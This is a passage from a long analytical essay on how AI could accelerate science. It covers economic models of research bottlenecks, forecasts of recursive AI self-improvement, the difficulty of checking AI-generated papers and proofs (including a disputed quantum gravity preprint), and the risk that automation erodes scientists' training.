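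A test of foresight would take much longer. Models and experts would both predict which current projects will matter most, and researchers would check the predictions after five or ten years. Funders would have to support some projects at random, because otherwise no one would learn whether the projects that everyone rejected would have mattered. There is no obvious reason why models could not predict better than the experts. Whether a project proves fruitful is partly a matter of fact, and a model that had read the history of every field might notice signs of promise that specialists miss.

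### Who should decide what is worth knowing?

Even perfect predictions would not settle what to study. Alvin Weinberg, then the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed five criteria for this choice in his 1963 essay *Criteria for Scientific Choice*. Two are internal, meaning that specialists can apply them within their own field: whether the field is ready for progress, and whether its scientists are competent. The three external criteria are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit. By scientific merit he meant how much the work illuminates neighbouring fields.

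AI could help with most of these. A system with knowledge of many fields might be especially good at judging how much work in one would help neighbouring fields. But someone must still decide how much each criterion counts, and people who agree on every score could disagree about the decision because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose a malaria project scores 5 out of 10 for technological merit, 3 for scientific merit and 9 for social merit, while a neutrino detector scores 2, 9 and 3. With equal weights, the malaria project scores higher, by 17 to 14. If scientific merit counts three times as much, the detector scores higher, by 32 to 23.

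DeBardeleben points out that automated ranking does not remove this problem, because the weights become part of the ranking rule and can shape a whole research programme. He also considers the objection that more capable agents would make selection easier too. He accepts that they could improve the analysis, but says reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority to act, which must come from an institution.

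Jimenez and colleagues treat judging what matters as something human scientists are good at. A better reason for leaving the final choice to people is that they pay for research and live with its consequences, which would remain true even if machines became better at predicting the results. But this reason gives scientists no special role, because a taxpayer or a malaria patient has as much right as a physicist to say how much a vaccine matters compared with a neutrino detector.

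## How much faster science would go

Estimates of how much AI could speed up science range from about twofold to more than tenfold, which would mean a hundred years of progress in less than ten. They differ mainly because researchers disagree about how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, instruments and human decisions.

### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a very large speed-up. They measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, and argue as follows:

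1. Running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper every year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less.
2. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
3. The number of AI "researchers" can therefore grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.
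4. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, probably about 4%. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times as fast.
5. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort will grow at nearly the AI rate, and technology will advance much faster.

At this rate, even if AI did only a thousandth as much research thinking as people do, it would catch up in just over two years, so a late start hardly matters. But MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. If the systems cannot do some essential part of it, adding more of them will not bring parity.

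Progress also does not rise in proportion to research effort, because each advance in a field tends to take more work than the last and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, almost doubling every year.

Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI effort still grows 5 times a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate. (A later passage puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which does not match their table, but the argument works with either figure.) To allow for the time and equipment that experiments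 need, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

If the years from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into one decade, the first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

Some of the inputs have changed since March 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing 3.3 times a year. If the computing power for running models grew at that rate, the factor of 25 would become 33. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assumed that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. Newer estimates range from a factor of 2.5 for the first stage of training at the largest scale to a factor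 of 10 for the whole process. The evidence therefore suggests growth at least as fast as they assumed, although the estimates for algorithms are very uncertain.

The weaker input is the price of running a model, which is measured at a fixed score on MMLU, a broad exam. Cheaper exam answers do not necessarily mean cheaper research. The argument also depends on how much computing power AI companies use to run models for research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

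### Steps that do not speed up

Suppose a project takes one year, and that thinking, reading and coding take up a share *p* of that time. If AI does this part *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s* of a year. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 100, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 years, so it goes about 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI a million times faster would barely help, because the other 40% of the work would take just as long.

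| Share of time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

The law helps explain why mathematics has moved so much faster than biology. AI can speed up almost all of a mathematician's work, while biologists had to wait a month for some of the liver organoids described earlier to grow.

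Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and that the slow part stays the same size. A laboratory with money to spare could run ten experiments at once, and better reasoning might show that it needs only three of them, which would shrink the slow part. A more general formula can account for some of these effects.

### When thinking only partly replaces experiments

Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimental work, both set to 1 today. With equal weights, research output is

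(½*T*^θ + ½*E*^θ)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ determines how well one input can replace the other. If θ is 1, output is the ordinary average, so enough thinking makes up for any lack of experiments. If θ is −1, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*). Ten times as much thinking then raises output to only 1.82, and unlimited thinking raises it to 2. At θ = −½ the limit is 4, and at θ = 0 there is no limit, so people who disagree fairly little about θ can disagree about whether output would at most double or could grow without limit.

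The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, bases a model of research on this kind of average. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and θ. For most of his examples, Jones sets θ to −1 and assumes that a third of the budget goes on machines and other non-labour costs.

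If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, those tasks would no longer hold back the rest, and output would rise by a factor of 1.5. A laboratory could also move the third of its budget that it had spent on those tasks to the remaining ones, for another factor of 1.5. Together, these changes would make research go 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. But machines here include microscopes, telescopes and buildings. If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

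Even a 1.44-fold gain would matter a great deal over time. If productivity grows 1.8% a year for 150 years, it ends up about 15 times as high. At 2.6%, 1.44 times that rate, it ends up about 47 times as high.

Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of these tasks, research could go up to 4 times as fast. They would need to take over about half for a tenfold speed-up, and if they took over 90%, research could go up to 225 times as fast. Jones therefore thinks that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. On this view, Amodei's "powerful AI" would not transform a field in which people still had to do most of the research tasks.

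The figure of 225 depends on scientific instruments becoming infinitely productive too. If half of the non-labour tasks stayed as they are, because telescopes and particle accelerators worked no faster, the same formula would give a gain of about 18. That is still enormous, but much of the highest estimate comes from faster instruments rather than from intelligence.

Jones has some evidence for θ = −1. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the exponent for hundreds of fields of science and technology. It was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But that study looked at how team members' contributions combine, so it is weaker evidence about whether a simulation can replace an experiment.

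He also argues from his own field, economics. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a calculation that would take him a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much. This is a good reason to expect little from speeding up one task, but it is weaker evidence about a system that speeds up reading, coding, analysis and planning all at once.

### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call essential tasks "weak links", because production cannot exceed what the scarcest one allows. Their estimate of how easily tasks can replace one another corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, so their bottlenecks are even tighter than Benjamin Jones's.

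If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Infinitely productive software would raise it by only about 1%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. These figures hold everything else fixed, including the rate at which AI produces new ideas.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation produces ideas that lead to further automation. In the slow scenario, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible,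 so the model stops being useful at that point.

The historical basis for these scenarios is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

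Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar conclusion by separating work that people can do remotely from work that requires a physical presence. A restaurant, for example, needs both a recipe and a cook, and after a certain point a better recipe adds very little. As AI improves, the benefit of more intelligence levels off unless physical capacity grows too. They took their figure for how well intelligence can replace physical work from research on workers and machines in manufacturing, rather than measuring it themselves.

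MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace of technology is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not limit it. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to make up a century's worth of progress overall.

Whether science would make a century of progress in a decade depends on how the speedups in different fields are averaged. Suppose half of all fields go 20 times as fast and the other half do not speed up at all. The ordinary average is 10.5, enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the harmonic mean is only 1.9. The ordinary average seems right for results that are valuable on their own, such as theorems, while the harmonic mean is closer to the truth for a goal that depends on many fields. Benjamin Jones points out that living much longer would require progress against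 cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, because any one of them can kill. Mathematics could therefore advance by a century while health advances far less.

### What would hold research back

Amodei, who asks how large the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, takes these limits seriously too. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his ideas, lists five limiting factors:

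- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take time to grow, however clever the biologist.
- **Missing data.** If a disease has only 50 known patients, a model cannot learn from 5,000.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are very hard to predict even for someone who knows the rules.
- **People.** Patients may decline to join a trial, and some decisions legally require a person.
- **Physical laws.** No signal can travel faster than light.

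Only the last is completely fixed. Money can buy more instruments and governments can change the rules for trials, but both take time.

DeBardeleben looks at the same problem from inside a laboratory. If reasoning became cheap, he argues, four other things would be scarce: selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice. His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, and it runs into each of them:

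1. **Selection.** AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme then chooses six to make.
2. **Physical access.** Only two of the six fit into the schedule of the instrument that has to measure them.
3. **Validation.** Scientists must connect the measurements to calibration records, the history of each sample and the assumptions behind the models before they can call either material a success.
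4. **Institutional choice.** A project leader may have to choose between the material that would teach scientists the most and the one that an urgent mission needs. Someone must be accountable for that decision.

If the agents proposed a million compositions, the instrument would still measure only two of them. DeBardeleben therefore thinks the amount of work AI systems do is a poor measure of scientific capacity. A laboratory could use millions of agent-hours and make little progress. He suggests asking whether the laboratory chooses informative experiments and draws well-supported conclusions from them.

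Self-driving laboratories would ease the shortage of physical access where samples and procedures are standard, but they would help much less with field expeditions, unique observations or very large facilities. Charles Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. This is a weaker limit than a full instrument schedule, because nothing physical prevents AI from learning to choose hypotheses.

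### Better reasoning can save experiments

Critics of the bottleneck argument reply that a laboratory with better reasoning would need fewer experiments. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. URSA's fusion capsule, which took far fewer simulations than the standard method, is already a small example of such savings.

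DeBardeleben's materials campaign shows how much this could help. If each material the laboratory measures has a 5% chance of success, two measurements produce 0.1 successes on average. If better reasoning raised the chance to 50%, they would produce one, a tenfold gain with no extra instrument time. Perfect selection could produce at most two successes, a 20-fold gain.

Choosing experiments better can multiply the number of successes by at most 1 divided by the current success rate. It could therefore help most in fields such as drug discovery, where most candidates fail. In a field where half of the experiments already succeed, it could at most double the successes. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this gain, because it treats the number of experiments as fixed.

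But DeBardeleben's point that reasoning cannot supply a missing measurement still applies. If a new alloy could either survive the heat or crack, given everything known about it, further thought will not reveal which will happen. Simulations have the same problem, because researchers need measurements to find out where they can trust the simulations.

These positions are compatible. Reasoning can replace an experiment only when existing evidence is enough to predict the result, even if nobody has made the prediction yet. The remaining disagreement is about how many of today's experiments could be replaced this way.

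MacAskill and Moorhouse implicitly assume that thinking can replace many experiments, because they allow for physical limits by requiring about ten times as much thinking. In the harmonic formula, if the number of experiments is fixed, no amount of extra thinking can make up for the missing ones. Their factor of 10 is a guess, and Jones's θ comes from research on human teams, so neither settles whether thinking can replace experiments in laboratory science.

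Jones suggests that researchers could take a particular kind of project, vary the amount of work that goes into each task, and measure the effect on the final result. For example, they could give some materials laboratories ten times as much AI analysis and others twice as much instrument time.

### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good place to look for an early speed-up because almost all of the work happens on computers, and the companies that build the best models also use them to do research.

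DeBardeleben reports OpenAI's internal figures showing that, by the middle of August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were also contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. This does not mean that research was going four times as fast, because agent days measure work rather than results, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's. The figures are also preliminary, and the company's growing supply of computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments.

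Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research is starting to speed itself up, with better AI helping researchers find better algorithms, which then produce better AI. They call the process self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or other outside inputs. Even AI that did all the research might not meet this condition, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

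The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. To meet that condition, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

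At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. As a rough illustration, one improvement would lead to a second 60% as large, then a third 36% as large, and so on until the effect died out. Together, including the first, they would total 2.5 times the original improvement. If the gain per point rose above 15%, each improvement would lead to a larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues call the 9% a back-of-the-envelope figure, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They think the true value has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which AI companies use their revenue to buy more chips. Including it would make the condition easier to meet.

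In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse were more optimistic about the loop, giving roughly even odds that AI systems able to replace human AI researchers would set off accelerating progress through software alone. This does not directly conflict with the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, because they measure the loop with today's AI, which still leaves much of the research to people.

It may be hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar quantity as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. At 1.05, each round of improvement is only 5% larger than the one before, so the acceleration might not be visible at first. Rapid progress can also come from other sources, such as a larger supply of chips, so it doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining.

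Experiments are a bottleneck in AI research, as they are in laboratory science, because they require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If testing a new idea requires a large training run, more ideas will not help much without more chips. An earlier attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

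Bottlenecks can also appear within the software. Suppose training has two essential parts with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part became free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of science, because it needs only the abilities that improve AI, such as optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could remain confined to work that is easy to check, including programming and many parts of mathematics. Biology might then have far better software but roughly the same number of useful experiments. But progress on easily checked tasks might eventually help with harder ones.

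### Forecasts and what they refer to

Forecasts about AI and science often appear to disagree when they are about different events. The table gives the event in each case.

| Source | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, but perhaps much later |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025 | AI can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires | Likely by 2045, possibly well before 2035 |
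| MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025 | A century of technological progress in under ten years | More likely than not in the decade after that |
| Bayesian Investor, July 2026 | The economy grows at least 30% a year | By 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario | The economy grows about 10% a year | 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | The economy grows 2.5% a year | 2075 |

The 30% forecast comes from a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The post gives 13% as the growth rate in Jones's fastest scenario for 2040, but the March 2026 version of his paper with Tonetti shows about 10%. Jones and Tonetti present their own figures as two extremes and expect reality to be a mixture, so neither figure is a prediction.

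Amodei's forecast could come true without any of the faster growth rates in the table. A model could outperform Nobel laureates at reasoning in 2028 while laboratories still waited for instruments and drug companies for trial results. An economy growing at 30% a year would probably need robots and new factories as well as better reasoning, so a forecast of when AI will outperform laureates is not a forecast of when growth will reach that rate.

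Growth figures are also a poor way to detect an early speed-up in science, because a discovery can take decades to affect the economy. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish more direct evidence: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With a few years of these figures, outsiders could see whether the gain per point is approaching 15%.

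## Checking results and keeping human expertise

Producing results faster adds to knowledge only if scientists can tell which results are right. Before a journal publishes a paper, referees (other experts in the field) look for mistakes, though they rarely repeat the work. Later, another group may replicate the result by running the experiment or analysis again. Scientists also test results by using them. If a published reaction fails in twenty other laboratories, chemists stop trusting it even if nobody publishes a rebuttal.

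Peer review alone is a weak check on AI-generated research. In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper based on original work by GPT-5, according to Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London examined the paper and concluded that GPT-5 had contributed incorrect ideas. He expects more papers to pass review because they look technically correct.

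### More results than referees

If a specialist needed 40 hours to referee each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, refereeing them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A hundred referees working full-time could finish in a little over seven weeks, but few people are qualified to judge any one of the more specialised results.

Referees could check a random sample instead. If they read 60 manuscripts and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the collection contained errors. Checking the sample would take little more than one working year, but they still wouldn't know which of the other 662 manuscripts to trust.

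In other fields, too, AI can produce research faster than people can check it. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about two and a half weeks. A referee who spent four hours on each paper would need nearly 17 weeks of full-time work to read them all.

Formal proofs can take time to check too. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models produced their Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, but that the Lean version was not ready until 16 October. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they also have a proof, but Woit describes it as tens of thousands of unchecked pages. At ten pages an hour, 20,000 pages would take one person a working year to check.

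### How many accepted claims are false?

Suppose a checker passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. How far people can trust the claims it accepts depends on how many were true to begin with. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims:

| | 90% of claims are true | 10% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 855 | 95 |
| False claims accepted | 10 | 90 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | About 1% | About 49% |

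The checker is equally good in both cases. When experiments are expensive, scientists discard most weak ideas before anyone else sees them. If AI makes it easy to turn every idea into a paper, the share of true claims could fall, and the literature would become less reliable even if review stayed as good as before. To prevent this, reviewers would have to reject a much larger share of false claims. If the checker passed only 1% of them, about 9% of the accepted claims in the right-hand column would be false.

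Jimenez and colleagues warn that the damage can compound when false results enter the literature, other researchers reuse them, and the next generation of models trains on them. Invented references are already common enough that arXiv, the website where many scientists post preprints, has publicised sanctions.

### AI as a checker

AI can also help check results. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study by SAI Labs of 168 papers selected for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). AI agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its materials, reran the experiments where possible and compared the results. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

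If an agent fails to reproduce a result, that doesn't show the claim is false. The code may be missing, the experiment may need too much computing power, or the agent may have made a mistake. A successful rerun is easier to interpret, but it only shows that the procedure gives the reported result. The experiment may still have been a poor test of the hypothesis.

In another study, a team led by Stanford University researchers used an AI tool to count objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, in papers from the NeurIPS conference. The average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. False alarms from the tool could inflate both numbers, but they would explain the increase only if they had become more common, perhaps because papers had grown longer.

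Some authors find such tools useful before they submit a paper. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback led them to run more experiments.

Having authors review an imperfect checker's warnings about their own papers is sensible, because they can usually recognise a false alarm. Suppose a paper contains 500 equations, six of them wrong, and a tool flags five of the wrong ones along with 20 correct ones. Only a fifth of the warnings are right, but the author can find five of the six errors by checking 25 equations instead of 500.

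The chemist Sebastian Pios of Zhejiang Lab in China found errors in a similar way. His model's predictions of boiling points kept disagreeing with a reference database that dates back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong until he looked up the original papers and found that the mistakes were in the database.

Judging a whole paper is harder for AI. An AI reviewer scored about three-quarters of the first 103 FARS papers between 5 and 6, so the scores give a scientist little help in choosing which to read first. Pal and Mueller built a program that also maps the papers by topic, novelty and type of weakness. It showed that low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods or too little statistical testing. But the scores and the criticisms came from the same AI reviewer, so neither would reveal a problem that it had missed.

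### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A second model can check the first one's decisions with little effort, but this adds little if both make the same mistakes. In the right-hand column of the table, the checker accepted 95 true claims and 90 false ones. A second checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones, reducing the false share from 49% to 9%. If it instead accepted half of the false claims that the first checker accepted, the share would be about 33%. If it repeated all of the first checker's mistakes, the share would stay at 49%.

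Models from different companies have often learned from many of the same texts, so an error common in those texts may mislead every model. DeBardeleben thinks that using several models can keep more lines of inquiry open, but that their agreement cannot show an idea is sound if they share training data and tend to fail in the same ways.

Checking an AI's answer against different evidence is more valuable than asking a second model. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) gives an example from history. Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. It named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man. Humphries then compared the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey, and both matched. The handwriting is stronger evidence than the second model's answer, because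 an error in texts both models had used could lead them to the same wrong name but would not make the handwriting match.

### Quantum gravity: no proof assistant and no quick experiment

Theoretical physicists can sometimes test a new formula against equations they already trust. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes work on gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Four physicists wanted a formula for an interaction that most of their colleagues thought could not happen. Their own answers, which covered up to six gluons, were complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours.

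The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, the formula also satisfied a standard equation for building interactions of many particles from simpler ones and a theorem about what happens when one particle has very little energy.

A theory of quantum gravity has fewer tests of this kind. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. If physicists treat gravity as small quantum ripples in a fixed spacetime, some calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, claims to avoid this problem for empty space. His method, in simplified form, is as follows:

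1. Take a region called a causal diamond, which contains every point that a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary.
2. Solve the part of Einstein's equations that restricts what can happen on those cones. This leaves a smaller set of quantities that describe the region.
3. Convert these quantities into quantum operators, without assuming a fixed spacetime.
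4. Join neighbouring regions by summing over all the quantum states of their shared boundary.

Chandrasekaran says each of these sums is finite. In one case, involving a pair of gravitons (the quanta of gravity), he gets a finite answer where the usual approximation gives infinity. This is mathematically possible. For example, the integral of e^(−*gx*)/(1 + *x*) from zero to infinity is about 4.08 when *g* is 0.01, but if you expand the integrand in powers of *g* before integrating, the leading term is the integral of 1/(1 + *x*), which is infinite.

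The preprint also recovers the accepted formula for black hole entropy, and Einstein's equations with quantum corrections at low energies. Chandrasekaran works at both OpenAI and Stanford. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), GPT-6 Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs over several months, using about 400 million tokens. Chandrasekaran thinks the scientist's role is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether the results matter.

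Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied the day after the preprint appeared. He thinks step 2 looks sound, but that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He suggests three tests for any such theory and says this one fails them all:

- **Black hole entropy.** The theory should explain the entropy by counting microscopic states. The preprint uses an indirect method, which relies on a region having a finite number of independent states. Oppenheim says the proof of this assumes what it sets out to show.
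- **Symmetry.** The physics should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Oppenheim says the preprint imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- **The classical limit.** The theory should reduce to general relativity on large scales. The preprint's argument relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum system changes over time, but Oppenheim says it never constructs one.

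The preprint's last appendix argues that its version of gravity satisfies a set of axioms, so the symmetry objection depends partly on whether that argument works. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* supports Oppenheim's doubts about the states in a causal diamond, pointing out that the argument for their existence uses a step that a footnote calls heuristic (reasonable but not proven).

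Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to compare the preprint with known obstacles to this kind of theory. They listed 21 and reported that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He has not checked every detail of their report, and he has a rival theory. But other physicists can check his main objections without trusting him or Claude, by looking for the missing operator themselves.

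Woit sees no reason to spend time on the preprint. In the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he argues that a Lean proof of something important gives mathematicians a reason to work through a badly written AI manuscript, but physicists have no such guarantee that the effort will be worthwhile. One reader replied that the preprint seemed very clearly written. Clear writing is weaker evidence of careful thought now that language models can produce fluent text on any subject.

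The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is more favourable. In Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*, he says the preprint contains work that would have taken years before AI. He calls it an interesting project and thinks that in the past a paper like this would have attracted less publicity, but also less fierce criticism.

Even a consistent theory would have to agree with nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with general relativity, which accounted for a known discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. It also predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers tested during the eclipse of 1919. Chandrasekaran's preprint makes no prediction that anyone can test today. Its agreement with the entropy formula is only a check against other calculations, because nobody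 has measured the entropy of a black hole.

The preprint's main claims are therefore unproven, and specialists will need to read it carefully to settle them, which may be slow. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger used Claude to go through the preprint because "nobody has the actual time to read papers anymore", and concluded that important problems remained.

Specialists who are both independent and candid may also be hard to find. Woit's *OpenAI Conference at KITP* reports that all six organisers of a 2026 conference on AI and physics were working for OpenAI, five of them as visiting scientists. Oppenheim's *Postquantum gravity* (2026) says that the people who know a theory's problems best are usually those working on it, and that they rarely discuss those problems in public, partly because funding is at stake.

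### Correct but not understood

Checking a result can show that it is right without showing why. Scientists who do not understand why a result holds may not know when it stops applying. Suppose a model correctly predicts which alloys survive at 600°C. If engineers know a layer of oxide protects the metal, they can ask whether the layer would survive at 900°C. With only the model's predictions, they must test each alloy again at that temperature or hope the pattern continues.

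An explanation can also help solve other problems. Mathematicians can reuse the method of a good proof, but a proof that nobody can follow gives them only the theorem.

The usual reply is that science already relies on things that scientists do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Biologists use statistical software without knowing how it performs each calculation. I think this reply is right about results that people can test repeatedly. Millions of patients had taken aspirin before anyone understood it, and statisticians can check the software. The reply is less convincing for a result that people will use only a few times, or in conditions where nobody has tested it.

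People can also come to understand a proof later. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 50 lines a page, that is about 1,500 pages instead of 348,000, which is still very long but possible for a person to read. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of OpenAI's Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. Somebody still has to check that such explanations match the code. OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof, for example, did not match its Lean proof.

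### Apprenticeship and loss of skill

People can check these results only if they have learned to recognise bad ones. They learn much of this through routine work. In DeBardeleben's example, a senior scientist asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret them. From failed runs and messy data, the junior scientist learns what is normal, and therefore what is surprising. If agents do this work, laboratories will need another way to teach this skill.

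One option is to keep some of the work manual. DeBardeleben cites a proposal by Richard Mitchell, based on practice in aviation and nuclear control, for "manual gates", which are points in an automated process where people do the work themselves to keep up their skills. Suppose a laboratory does 100 analyses a year and a student does ten of them by hand, at 20 hours each. The total of 200 hours, or five working weeks, seems a reasonable amount of time to spend training someone who can check the other 90.

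Some evidence suggests that people are losing entry-level work. DeBardeleben cites payroll data showing a widening employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. But the data cover many occupations, not just science, and do not show that AI caused the gap.

Jimenez and colleagues cite a 2026 economic argument by Acemoglu and colleagues that could apply even if jobs survive. If AI gives people good answers, they have less reason to gain detailed knowledge themselves. That may suit each person, but society could lose the human knowledge it needs for deeper advances.

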